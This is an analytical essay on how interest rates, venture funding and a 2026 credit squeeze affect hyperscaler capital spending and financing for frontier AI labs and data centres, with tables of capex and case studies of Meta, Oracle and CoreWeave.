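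An investor with enough money for two rounds doesn't solve the problem, because it would face the same calculation before the second round and stop. It could hand over all the money at the start, but then it couldn't stop if the results were bad. The option to stop matters most for the most experimental companies, so financing risk affects them most. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that an owner is safe only if the returns on its wealth can pay for every round. That requires wealth of x/r, where x is the cost of a round and r is the required return. If each round costs $5 million and the required return is 10 percent, the owner needs $50 million.

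### What tighter money did to innovation

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. Howell, Lerner and colleagues found in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* that innovation at companies funded this way rises and falls with the economy even more than innovation in general. That fits the theory, but recessions also reduce demand for new products, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

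Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, came closer. They used changes in the US central bank's interest rate between 1969 and 2007 that economic conditions at the time didn't explain, and tracked innovation over the following years. They report these effects for an unexpected rise of one percentage point:

| Measure | Estimated fall | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in intellectual property, including research | about 1% | over 2 years |
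| Research spending at listed companies | about 3% | after 2–3 years |
| Venture capital investment | up to 25% | within 3 years |
| Patent filings in important new technologies | up to 9% | after 3–4 years |

The important technologies are about 300, such as cloud computing, that emerged after 1976 and that companies later discussed often with investors. Patent filings in other technologies fell by about half as much. The venture capital estimate is imprecise because the historical data are noisy, but the gap between 25 percent and 3 percent is large. This gap suggests that tight money reduces research at established companies much less than research that depends on a funding round.

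Weaker demand explains part of the fall, since even large listed companies with plenty of money filed fewer patents. But investment also fell in early-stage startups, many of which had nothing to sell yet, so investors had probably become less willing to take risks. Ma and Zimmermann give little weight to the yearly cost of capital, partly because the rate rises were temporary.

Their estimates describe ordinary times and may not apply to AI. They point out that electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and that computing advanced through the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. They suggest that tight money may shrink a technological revolution without stopping it, though they didn't test this formally.

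### A lab waiting for its next round

Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash, earns $1 billion a month and spends $2 billion a month. Of that spending, $1.2 billion goes to training and experiments, and the rest goes to serving customers and running the company. The lab loses $1 billion a month, so its runway, the time until the cash runs out, is 12 months.

If investors value the lab at half what its founders hoped, the founders give up a larger stake, but the lab can keep its training plans. If the round comes at month 18 instead of month 12, the lab's cash has to last six months longer. It can then lose only $667 million a month, so it has to cut training and experiments by 28 percent from the start. If no round ever comes, it has to live on its revenue and cut them by 83 percent. The lab doesn't know which will happen, so a cautious lab starts cutting early. In October 2008, Douglas Leone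 of the venture firm Sequoia warned a colleague in an email that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

If the same lab belonged to a hyperscaler making $10 billion a month in operating profit, its loss would take a tenth of that profit, and no outside investor would have to approve it. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's rule, an owner earning a 10 percent return needs $120 billion of cash-generating assets to cover a loss of $12 billion a year, and this hyperscaler has far more. Its managers could still close the lab, but not because a funding round had failed. The contrast with a standalone lab is less sharp now that free cash flow is negative at most hyperscalers. A hyperscaler that wanted to stop raising money could still pay its researchers, but it would have to slow construction, which would eventually leave them with less compute.

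### Whether fast growth protects a lab

A lab with fast-growing revenue may still be able to raise money when others can't. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, investors fund a good enough company even in a closed market. Lenders with limited capacity also have reason to lend to their best customers first. A lab whose revenue keeps growing as fast as Anthropic's has could look safer than most other companies seeking money.

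Growth can also remove the need for a funding round. If the hypothetical lab's revenue grows by 10 percent a month and its costs stay flat, it breaks even after about eight months and uses less than $5 billion of its cash. But labs tend to buy more compute as they grow. If costs also grow by 10 percent a month, the monthly loss grows at the same rate, and the runway shrinks from 12 months to about eight. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, companies that need more money per round are also more exposed to a closed market, and frontier labs need more than almost any startup before them. Even investors who think highly of a lab may be unable to add another $10 billion to their stake.

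A good test would compare labs that grew at different rates before seeking money in the same closed market. If growth protects labs, the faster-growing ones should raise the full amount they seek, perhaps at a lower valuation, without new guarantees from suppliers such as Google or Broadcom. A lab postponing a round or cutting its training plans while its sales are still growing fast would be evidence against this. The test should use growth from before the market closed, because a lab that raises money can buy more compute and serve more customers, so later growth may result from the funding.

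## Why AI spending grew through the 2022–2025 rate rises

Between March 2022 and July 2023, the US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, from near zero to 5.25–5.5 percent. It held the rate there until September 2024, then cut it in steps to 3.5–3.75 percent by December 2025. The Fed was responding to inflation, not AI, so the period is a rough natural experiment in how AI spending changes when borrowing becomes much more expensive.

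### Rates and spending year by year

The rates below come from the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*. The spending figures are in billions of dollars and come mostly from Fitzgerald's yearly counts, the latest of which is Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. They include equipment on finance leases, a form of borrowing in which a company pays for a server over its useful life.

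| Year | Policy rate at year end | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 73.7 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 143.3 |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 67.5 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 159.4 |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 155.3 |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 83.9 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 251.2 |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 134.7 | 91.5 | 118.0 | 72.2 | 416.4 |

The four companies' spending grew 11 percent in 2022, fell 3 percent in 2023 and rose sharply in 2024, when the policy rate stayed at its peak until mid-September. The 2023 dip came from Amazon, which cut spending on warehouses after overbuilding them during the pandemic. Excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, AWS, the four companies' total rose about 6 percent that year. But AWS also cut its spending by 10 percent, its first cut ever.

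Growth was about as fast in 2024 (62 percent) as in 2025 (66 percent), so the rate cuts don't seem to have started the boom. Epoch AI fitted a curve to quarterly figures for these four companies and Oracle, and found growth of 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023, before the Fed's last increase, to the end of 2025.

By contrast, venture capital shrank in 2023, though AI startups escaped most of the cuts. Crunchbase counted $285 billion of startup funding worldwide that year, 38 percent less than in 2022, and SiliconANGLE (2024) listed high interest rates among the causes. According to Tech Brew (2023), North American funding fell by half in the first six months of 2023, while AI's share of US venture money rose to 26 percent, from an average of about 12 percent between 2018 and 2022. If total funding halves and AI's share rises by that much, AI startups receive about 8 percent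 more money than before and all other startups 58 percent less. The periods don't match exactly, but investors seem to have mostly spared AI in 2023 and greatly increased its funding only later. Bain & Company's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), which seems to define AI more narrowly, puts its share of global funding at 7 percent in 2023, 15 percent in 2024 and over a quarter in 2025, the best year for venture funding since 2021.

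### Meta's retreat

Meta is the clearest case of a big AI builder cutting its plans while rates rose. By October 24, 2022, its shares had fallen more than 60 percent since January (Botros, 2022). That day Altimeter, an investment firm that held Meta shares, published a letter urging the company to cut staff costs by at least a fifth and annual capital spending by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion. Altimeter blamed Meta's excesses on "a zero rate world" (BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

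Two days later Meta (2022) announced that its quarterly profit had fallen by 52 percent and its free cash flow had fallen from $9.5 billion to $173 million. It still planned to spend $34–39 billion on capital investment in 2023, and AI capacity accounted for nearly all of the increase. In November it laid off about 11,000 people. In February, Meta (2023) lowered the plan to $30–33 billion and took a $1.34 billion charge for data-centre assets it had abandoned after cancelling several projects. Its shares rose 17 percent in after-hours trading, according to AlphaStreet. Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, 23 percent less than the midpoint of its October plan.

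Meta could have afforded its original spending plan. It had bought back $27.9 billion of its shares in 2022, nearly as much as it spent on capital investment, and it authorised another $40 billion of buybacks on the day it announced the spending cut. Meta said it was switching to a cheaper data-centre design that could handle both AI and other work.

Higher rates may still have played a part through their effect on shareholders. Meta's virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 in pursuit of distant profits, which lose the most value when rates rise. But shareholders had other reasons to be angry, since quarterly revenue had fallen by 4 percent while costs rose by 19 percent. Meta lowered its plan even though ChatGPT had come out on November 30, between the two announcements.

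### Paying from cash

Alphabet had little need to borrow because its operations generated more than enough cash to cover its capital spending. In 2023 they brought in $101.7 billion, of which it spent $32.3 billion on capital investment and $62 billion on share buybacks. In 2024 its operating cash flow rose by $23.6 billion and its capital spending by $20.2 billion, according to its annual report, so the extra cash could cover the whole increase. Amazon reported operating cash flow of $115.9 billion in 2024, against capital spending of $83.9 billion.

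The differences between companies also fit this explanation. Meta and Amazon, the two that cut spending in 2023, had the weakest free cash flow in 2022. Meta's had roughly halved, from about $38 billion to $18 billion. Amazon's measure of its free cash flow after equipment leases and similar payments was -$12.8 billion in 2022 and recovered to $35.5 billion in 2023 as the company cut back. Microsoft and Alphabet, whose free cash flow was stronger, didn't cut. Four companies are a small sample, though, and both Meta and Amazon had other motives for cutting. Amazon, for example, had too many warehouses and a new chief executive who wanted more profit.

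The companies had enough cash to keep building without borrowing, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to. Alphabet could have roughly doubled its capital spending in 2023 by halving its buybacks, but it chose not to. Building must have become more attractive by 2024.

### Interest on savings

Some AI builders also made money from higher rates. Alphabet received $4.5 billion of interest in 2024 and paid less than $0.3 billion. Crane Data quotes a press report that Microsoft's quarterly interest income rose from $552 million to $905 million over a year, while its interest payments stayed at $492 million a quarter. The report attributed this to Microsoft having fixed rates on its debt but not on its savings. Only about one in ten nonfinancial companies in the S&P 500 earned more interest than they paid, according to Trentmann (2024), *Corporate America is making tons of easy money just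 by parking piles*.

The gains from higher interest rates were too small to explain the boom in AI spending. Microsoft gained about $1.4 billion a year, compared with $41 billion of capital spending in 2023. Alphabet's interest income grew by $0.6 billion in 2024, about 3 percent of the increase in its capital spending. Some of the gains also made up for earlier bond losses, which were $3 billion at Microsoft in 2022, according to MIT Sloan.

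The logic also has a problem, because higher interest rates give a company more interest income to spend on a data centre but also raise the return the data centre has to beat.

### Higher expected returns

Expected earnings didn't have to rise much to outweigh the rate increases. If a company's cost of capital had risen by the full 5.25 points, from 7 to 12.25 percent, the yearly charge for the $15 billion cluster described earlier would have gone up by 19 percent. That surely overstates the effect, yet a company that came to expect a fifth more income from the cluster, after running costs, would still have had as much reason to build it as before.

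ChatGPT gave companies reason to expect much more than that, and the order in which they raised their spending is consistent with this. Microsoft hosted ChatGPT through its partnership with OpenAI, so it was the first company that had to supply computing power for the new demand. It raised its capital spending by 45 percent in 2023, while rates were still rising. The others followed in 2024. S&P Global quotes Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, attributing her company's increase to the long-term growth that AI applications offered.

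Cloud companies' results are better evidence of demand than what their executives tell shareholders. AWS's sales growth rose from about 12–13 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2024, and its operating profit rose from $24.6 billion to $39.8 billion. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $1.7 billion to $6.1 billion. But AI still brought in only a small fraction of AWS's revenue in 2024, as Fitzgerald points out, so most of that profit came from ordinary cloud computing. The companies were building for demand they expected but mostly didn't have yet. Nobody measured those expectations directly, and inferring them from the spending would be circular.

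The one-year delay at Alphabet and Amazon is only weak evidence against this explanation, because even experienced builders need a long time to get servers running after they decide to build. AWS also had trouble getting chips. Fitzgerald suggests that it had clashed with Nvidia, the dominant supplier, and received fewer H100 processors than would be expected from its share of the cloud market.

### Fear of falling behind

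Perhaps the companies stopped calculating returns and were determined not to let a rival win. The best evidence for this is that all four raised capital spending as a share of revenue in 2024 and 2025, reaching record levels in 2025. Meta's share was the highest, at 44 percent, although it had no cloud business to rent out spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

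The record for 2023 is harder to reconcile with this view. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business more than anything else in the industry, yet Alphabet raised its capital spending by only 2 percent that year. Chip shortages don't fully explain this, since Google designs its own AI chips. Meta's managers told investors in October 2022 that the returns on its AI capacity would determine how much it invested after 2023, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'22 Earnings Update*. Microsoft also appears to have considered returns, even once the race was under way. In late 2024 it slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending growth would slow, though it reversed that guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics notes that Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time.

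Rivalry is also hard to separate from expected returns. If Google believed that a competitor's chatbot could take half its search profits, then the return on building a better one included the profits it would otherwise lose, and a careful calculation might justify enormous spending. Rivalry probably increased spending after 2023, but mostly by raising the cost of not building. This cost and the prospect of new revenue seem to best explain the timing of the boom, and companies' plentiful cash explains why lenders couldn't stop it.

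### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what the four companies would have spent if rates had stayed near zero. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the first rate increase, so interest rates and demand for AI rose at almost the same time, and the table shows only their combined effect. If higher rates reduced the four companies' spending by a tenth in 2024, the reduction would be roughly $28 billion, more than AWS invested in 2023. It would not be visible in the table because spending still grew by 62 percent.

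Companies decided on much of their 2023 capital spending in 2022 or earlier, which makes it even harder to tell why the total was flat that year. It may reflect a late response to the first rate increases, after-effects of the pandemic or the time it took to redesign data centres for AI.

The period also offers little evidence about how lenders affect AI spending, because they financed so little of it. Finance leases paid for up to 80 percent of AWS's infrastructure as recently as 2019, but almost none by 2022. At the end of 2024, Alphabet owed $11.9 billion on its long-term notes and had $95.7 billion in cash and securities. Meta had no long-term debt at the end of 2021. The period therefore mostly shows how companies that could fund their own spending responded to higher rates, and the finance chiefs surveyed in 2012 had already said that such companies would mostly ignore a rise in borrowing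 costs.

That protection had weakened by 2025. Alphabet's capital spending rose from 32 percent of its operating cash flow in 2023 to 56 percent in 2025, and Amazon's rose from 72 percent in 2024 to 97 percent in 2025. Meta's long-term debt had reached $58.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026), and the company bought back no shares in the last quarter of that year. These companies therefore had much less spare cash when rates began to rise again in 2026.

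### Who felt the squeeze

When the big technology companies cut costs, they cut jobs more than data centres. Rapp and Heimer (2024) noted in *Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, and other tech giants are cutting back on headcount* that spending on hardware and property kept rising sharply after the layoffs of 2023. Oracle, a large cloud company outside the top four, cut its capital spending by 27 percent in 2023, by Fitzgerald's count. Smaller companies were more exposed to the rate increases. Over 40 percent of the debt of small US listed companies was in revolving credit (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), and the interest on such loans usually rises with market rates.

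Young startups fared worst. In November 2023, early-stage funding was 34 percent lower than a year before, while late-stage funding was about 7 percent higher, according to Crunchbase figures in Fortune (2023). Venture firms also had trouble raising money. PitchBook counted 1,344 venture funds that raised capital in 2024, down from 2,333 in 2023, GamesBeat reported.

Several smaller AI labs gave up their independence in 2024:

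- In March, Microsoft hired much of the staff of Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman.
- In June, Amazon agreed to hire most of Adept's employees and pay about $330 million to license its technology.
- In August, Google took on the founders of Character.AI and about 30 of its researchers, and paid a licence fee of about $2 billion that helped buy out early investors.

The sums come from press reports that OODA Loop (2024) summarised. Amazon made a similar deal with the robotics startup Covariant. Character.AI survived as a company, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would use other companies' models and focus on its chatbots.

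PYMNTS, summarising the Wall Street Journal, described these deals as rescues of startups that had found they lacked the cash to develop large language models. A rival explanation is that big companies wanted the researchers and had to avoid the competition authorities. Google and Character.AI did consider an outright acquisition but concluded that regulators would probably block it. This rival explanation accounts for the unusual form of the deals better than for why promising labs were for sale.

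Interest rates were probably not the main reason some smaller AI labs ran short of money. Almost a third of all AI venture funding in 2024 went to companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, according to Crunchbase's annual review, reposted by CryptoRank. In the last quarter, three companies raised $22 billion of the $93 billion that went to startups worldwide. Investors were willing to fund frontier labs at 2024 interest rates, but they chose only a few. Each new generation of models cost several times as much as the last, so some of the smaller labs would probably have run short even if rates had stayed near zero. Higher rates did make investors more selective and gave those labs less time to prove themselves.

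## The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to 3.75–4 percent, its first increase since July 2023. During the earlier rises, the largest AI builders had enough cash that they hardly needed to borrow. By autumn 2026 most of them were spending more than they took in, and the neoclouds and developers around them had always had to borrow. Tighter credit was therefore more likely to slow construction this time.

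### Rates and inflation

The Fed was again responding to inflation. *Will the Fed Blink?* (Sri-Kumar, 2026) reports that the Fed's preferred measure of consumer prices rose 3.5 percent in the year to August and 3.8 percent in the year to October, well above the 2 percent target. The Fed did not change its rate in October, but long-term rates matter more for financing a building. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that a bad inflation figure on October 14 briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30 percent. The yield fell back by the end of the day, apparently because investors were selling AI shares and bonds to buy government debt.

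A quarter-point rise adds less than 1 percent to the yearly cost of the $15 billion cluster described earlier, so the Fed's move did little by itself. The cost of data-centre debt had risen much more. Top-rated data-centre bonds yielded under 5 percent at the start of 2026 and nearly 7 percent by October, according to Carolyn Campbell of Morgan Stanley, quoted in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). For a building that lasts 20 years and is funded entirely by such debt, a rise from 5 to 7 percent increases the yearly charge by 18 percent. Many owners have already fixed their rents in long leases and can't pass the increase on to tenants.

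By October, data-centre owners had sold about $22 billion of bonds backed by rents or mortgages, only just level with a year earlier, while most other AI borrowing was growing very fast. Campbell thinks these bonds become much harder to issue as borrowing costs approach 8 percent.

### The fall in new debt

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80 percent, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. But monthly totals vary widely because a few giant companies sell very large bonds when it suits them, and the year as a whole was a record. By late October, cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds, over six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026).

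Construction didn't fall as much as borrowing did. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $70 billion a month in the third quarter. They could pay for September's construction out of current earnings, savings and money they had borrowed earlier in the year.

Bond prices are better evidence that lenders had become reluctant. All four high-yield data-centre bonds issued between July and about the start of October sold below face value, compared with three of the previous ten, according to Morgan Stanley data in The Information, relayed by 董. CleanSpark, the bitcoin miner building for Meta, also had to promise to repay its debt in instalments. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, which had all led large AI loans, had become more cautious. Still, no major deal had been withdrawn by then.

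The reluctance was mostly about AI. The extra yield investors wanted on hyperscalers' bonds had risen by about 0.25 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.04 for investment-grade bonds in general. In November, corporate bond spreads overall were still below their long-run median, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's review.

### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a data-centre campus that Oracle has agreed to rent as part of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. About 20 banks lent some $18 billion for it in late 2025 and planned to sell much of the debt to other investors. By September 19 banks were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and the resale had stalled, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. The banks had to keep more Oracle debt than they had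 intended, which left them less room for new loans.

Five days later, news emerged that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside a company's control. In *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, Peck (2026) traces the notice to setbacks including the New Mexico land commissioner's rejection of part of the plans over the summer. Residents had been fighting the project since at least 2025. The Information reported that the immediate reason was a delay in the power supply. Oracle says the project remains on schedule, and people familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the power never arrived.

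The developer already had its money, so finance didn't cause this delay, but the delay made it harder for others to raise money. Investors briefly demanded much higher yields on other data-centre bonds that depend on Oracle's rent, and lenders began to read their contracts more closely. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, explains that many projects combine loans, insurance and payments triggered by milestones, so one missed milestone can expose several backers to losses. However, the loan had lost value before the notice, when investors were already worried about Oracle's growing debt and its July downgrade.

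### CoreWeave and the shelved share sales

On October 14, the day of the inflation figure, investors sold CoreWeave's bonds for a second day and pushed their yields above 15 percent. Its shares fell about 15.5 percent. Phillips and Peck found no clear trigger, but the company had an obvious weakness. It had $72 billion of liabilities, and its data centre leases ran for 15 years or more while its customers' contracts were shorter, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally. The shares rebounded after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended the company.

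Creditors were still worried six weeks later. By the prices Moltzen collected for November 30, a lender that wanted five years of insurance against default on $10 million of CoreWeave's debt had to pay roughly $2.3 million at the start and another $500,000 each year. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40 percent of their money after a default, that price implies about a two-in-three chance of default within five years. The same calculation gives about one in four for Oracle. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

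The higher yields made it more expensive for CoreWeave to borrow for its next clusters but didn't affect those already running. Raising money from shareholders also got harder. Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia, shelved a share offering that would have valued it at over $30 billion. SB Energy, a SoftBank company developing data centres for OpenAI, put its own offering on hold. According to Financial Times figures cited by Parekh, SB Energy needs $174 billion to deliver $430 billion of contracted revenue and hasn't finished any data centres. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned five gigawatts, according to its chief executive.

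Anthropic also moved its planned share offering from October to November. According to 高, The Wall Street Journal reported that one reason was a call by the heads of the largest AI companies for slower development, so the delay is poor evidence of a shortage of money.

### Stricter terms

In late October, journalists interviewed more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data-centre deals, and all said raising money had become clearly harder than a few months before. 金融界, which relays the interviews, gives several reasons. A large European bank was close to its limit on lending to the sector and said selling a loan or passing on its risk could take five months. Some insurers that normally take on part of that risk had reached their own limits months earlier. The private-equity firm KKR was avoiding remote sites because they would be hard to reuse after the lease ended, and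 its rival Carlyle had walked away from several deals.

Lenders also commonly refused deals because of exit clauses. One hedge fund turned down a deal because a party could leave the contract if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar clauses that applied after 180 days. A higher interest rate does little to solve this problem. If the tenant, a lab or hyperscaler, gives up its right to leave, the developer may get its loan, but the tenant then bears more of the risk of delay.

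Some borrowers still got money by paying more. Volta, a neocloud, was seeking $5 billion for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that the deal had high interest rates and a special provision on credit ratings. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, which arranged the loan, had to raise the yield above 11 percent to attract investors. By then at least 18 data-centre financings in the high-yield bond and loan markets had double-digit yields.

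Banks and loan investors tightened terms again in November, even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and neoclouds shelved some bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). The site writes its articles with AI. It cites Reuters for the stricter terms, but the shelved sales need better confirmation.

### The large companies kept borrowing

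According to company filings that Moltzen gathered, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised about $50 billion and another €15 billion between October 29 and November 5. The dollar amount alone was more than twice what all AI borrowers worldwide had raised in September. Even Oracle found buyers, although it paid more than the others. Alphabet borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars on November 19.

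By November 29, AI-related borrowing for the month had reached $80 billion, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That took the year's total to $599 billion, against $226 billion in all of 2025. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's figure of over $680 billion uses a different definition, so the gap between the two totals doesn't reflect a change in borrowing. Companies with investment-grade ratings sold most of this debt, and their pause in September proved temporary.

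The rebound is less informative about neoclouds and small developers, and it may even have hurt them, because a fund that caps its AI debt has less room for a developer's bonds after buying Meta's notes. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) concluded on November 6 that funding could slow but was unlikely to stop.

Share prices were more volatile, partly for reasons unrelated to credit. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, according to Lichtenberg, and by late November the Nasdaq had fallen 18 percent from its peak. The index jumped 6.5 percent on November 23 after Nvidia brought him back.

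The Fed meets next on December 8–9. All 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected a rise to 4–4.25 percent, and 52 expected at least one more, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* reports that some policymakers discussed a half-point rise at their October meeting. The fall in AI shares and bonds could change policymakers' plans, but economist Tim Duy, quoted in Irwin's *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (2026), thinks the fall would have to become considerably worse to prevent further rises in January and March.

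Old debt gives the largest companies some protection from these increases. Moltzen lists four bonds from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon that fall due in the first half of 2027, worth $9.5 billion in total. If the companies replaced all of them at rates five percentage points higher, their combined interest bill would rise by less than $0.5 billion a year.

### What held projects up

Construction was running late before credit tightened. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be delayed. According to Parekh, the Financial Times later cited a count of at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026. The count comes from RegLayer, a firm that tracks regulation, so it probably reflects permits and local opposition more than a lack of money. More than 1,000 communities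 had tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year.

The best-documented cases show the same difference. Parekh takes the Loughton case from a Telegraph report. Nscale, the neocloud involved, says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged.

| Project or company | What happened | Main cause | Known effect on construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Oracle reserved the right to delay rent | Permits, local opposition and late power | Delays, though Oracle says it is on schedule |
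| Nscale's site in Loughton, England | Microsoft reportedly withdrew as main customer | No grid power expected until the 2030s | Nscale is considering other power sources and sites |
| SB Energy's data centres for OpenAI | Share offering on hold | Weak demand from investors | None reported |
| Firmus | Share offering shelved | Weak demand from investors | None reported |
| Volta's project in Norway | Loan yield rose above 11 percent | Cautious lenders | None reported |

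Permits and power had already delayed particular sites, while the financial setbacks mostly affected companies' ability to pay for later work. A project that never gets funded is also harder to notice than one a land commissioner rejects, because its developer may stop looking for money. So the table probably understates the effect of finance.

The causes also reinforce each other. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) lists opposition to development among the reasons for lenders' caution. Voters then turned against data centres in the November midterm elections, according to *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A shortage of grid power can increase how much a developer has to borrow. The Texas campus that Anthropic will rent is getting its own gas power plant to avoid waiting for the grid. 董, relaying the Financial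 Times, notes that lenders then have to assess a power station as well as a data centre. Google's backing starts only once the campus is finished, so until then investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) puts the total financing package at $16 billion.

### Whether frontier labs cut back

As of early December 2026, no public report described a frontier lab cutting or postponing training capacity because of the squeeze. This is only weak evidence that none did, since labs rarely publish their training schedules. The labs were also mostly using clusters financed well before September.

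According to Mills, Anthropic's free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter, and its revenue was nearly 50 percent higher than in the second. A lab in that position can survive a closed funding market without immediately cutting its experiments. But the cash flow figure covers a single quarter, and free cash flow can make a company that rents most of its compute look stronger than it is. When a special purpose vehicle borrows billions to buy chips for Anthropic, the purchase doesn't appear in Anthropic's capital spending. Depending on how accountants classify the lease, part of the rent may not reduce free cash flow either. Anthropic can therefore have positive free cash flow while its growth still depends on other companies' ability to borrow.

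OpenAI needs outside money more directly. In an internal presentation in July, it projected total free cash flow of −$278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by 高. The projected shortfall averages about $56 billion a year, assuming revenue grows almost tenfold, from $36 billion to $350 billion.

The squeeze could reach either lab through a supplier before it affects the lab's own finances. Nscale has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, which Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia runs late. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. If Nscale can't raise the money to install the rest on time, Anthropic may be free to leave, but it would have to find another supplier with available chips and power.

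## How long a funding cut takes to reach the supply of compute

The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 had no visible effect on frontier labs by December, partly because of the long lead time between deciding to fund computing capacity and using it. For a large data centre, this lead time is usually between one and four years, so a funding cut today would mostly reduce the compute that labs have in 2028 and later.

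### From an empty site to a running cluster

A developer starts with land, permits and a power supply, and power can take the longest. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from the investment newsletter ambitioncapital, puts the wait for grid power at four to seven years in many core AI markets, up from two to three in 2024. The estimate is rough, but the newsletter also cites a regulatory filing showing that the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will have their own gas plants to avoid the wait, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A developer that gives up at this stage loses little beyond its deposits and fees.

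Construction comes next. Epoch AI found that the gigawatt-scale sites it tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks typically takes 150 days after the roof is on. Large campuses open one building at a time. Lenders have usually committed their money by this stage, and can refuse further payments only if the developer breaks the loan's terms, for example by missing a deadline.

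Chips make up most of the cost, and companies pay for them late. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion in total, according to The Information. Lenders release the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages, and Epoch AI expects them to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. Chips go into service soon after they reach a site. CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

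Most contracts are private, so little is publicly known about what cancelling costs. The $1.34 billion charge that Meta took for cancelled data-centre projects was less than 5 percent of its capital spending in 2023. Leaving a finished building can cost far more. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, one of the sites it rents for Anthropic, Google must either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or fund a termination payment towards the project's $3.2 billion of debt.

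The more a company has already spent, the less it saves by stopping. Suppose a slump cuts the expected value of the $15 billion cluster described earlier from $18 billion to $12 billion. A company that hasn't started should cancel, but one that has spent $4 billion on the buildings needs only another $11 billion to finish something worth $12 billion. It should carry on, even though the project as a whole now loses money, unless it can sell the unfinished site for more than $1 billion.

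Another company may also take over a site. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft then agreed to use the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In a general slump, there might be no other company willing to take over.

### Why investors fund in steps

In September 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that labs' compute would soon grow more slowly. Investors fund AI in steps because returns are uncertain, as they do with startups, and each step takes longer as projects get bigger.

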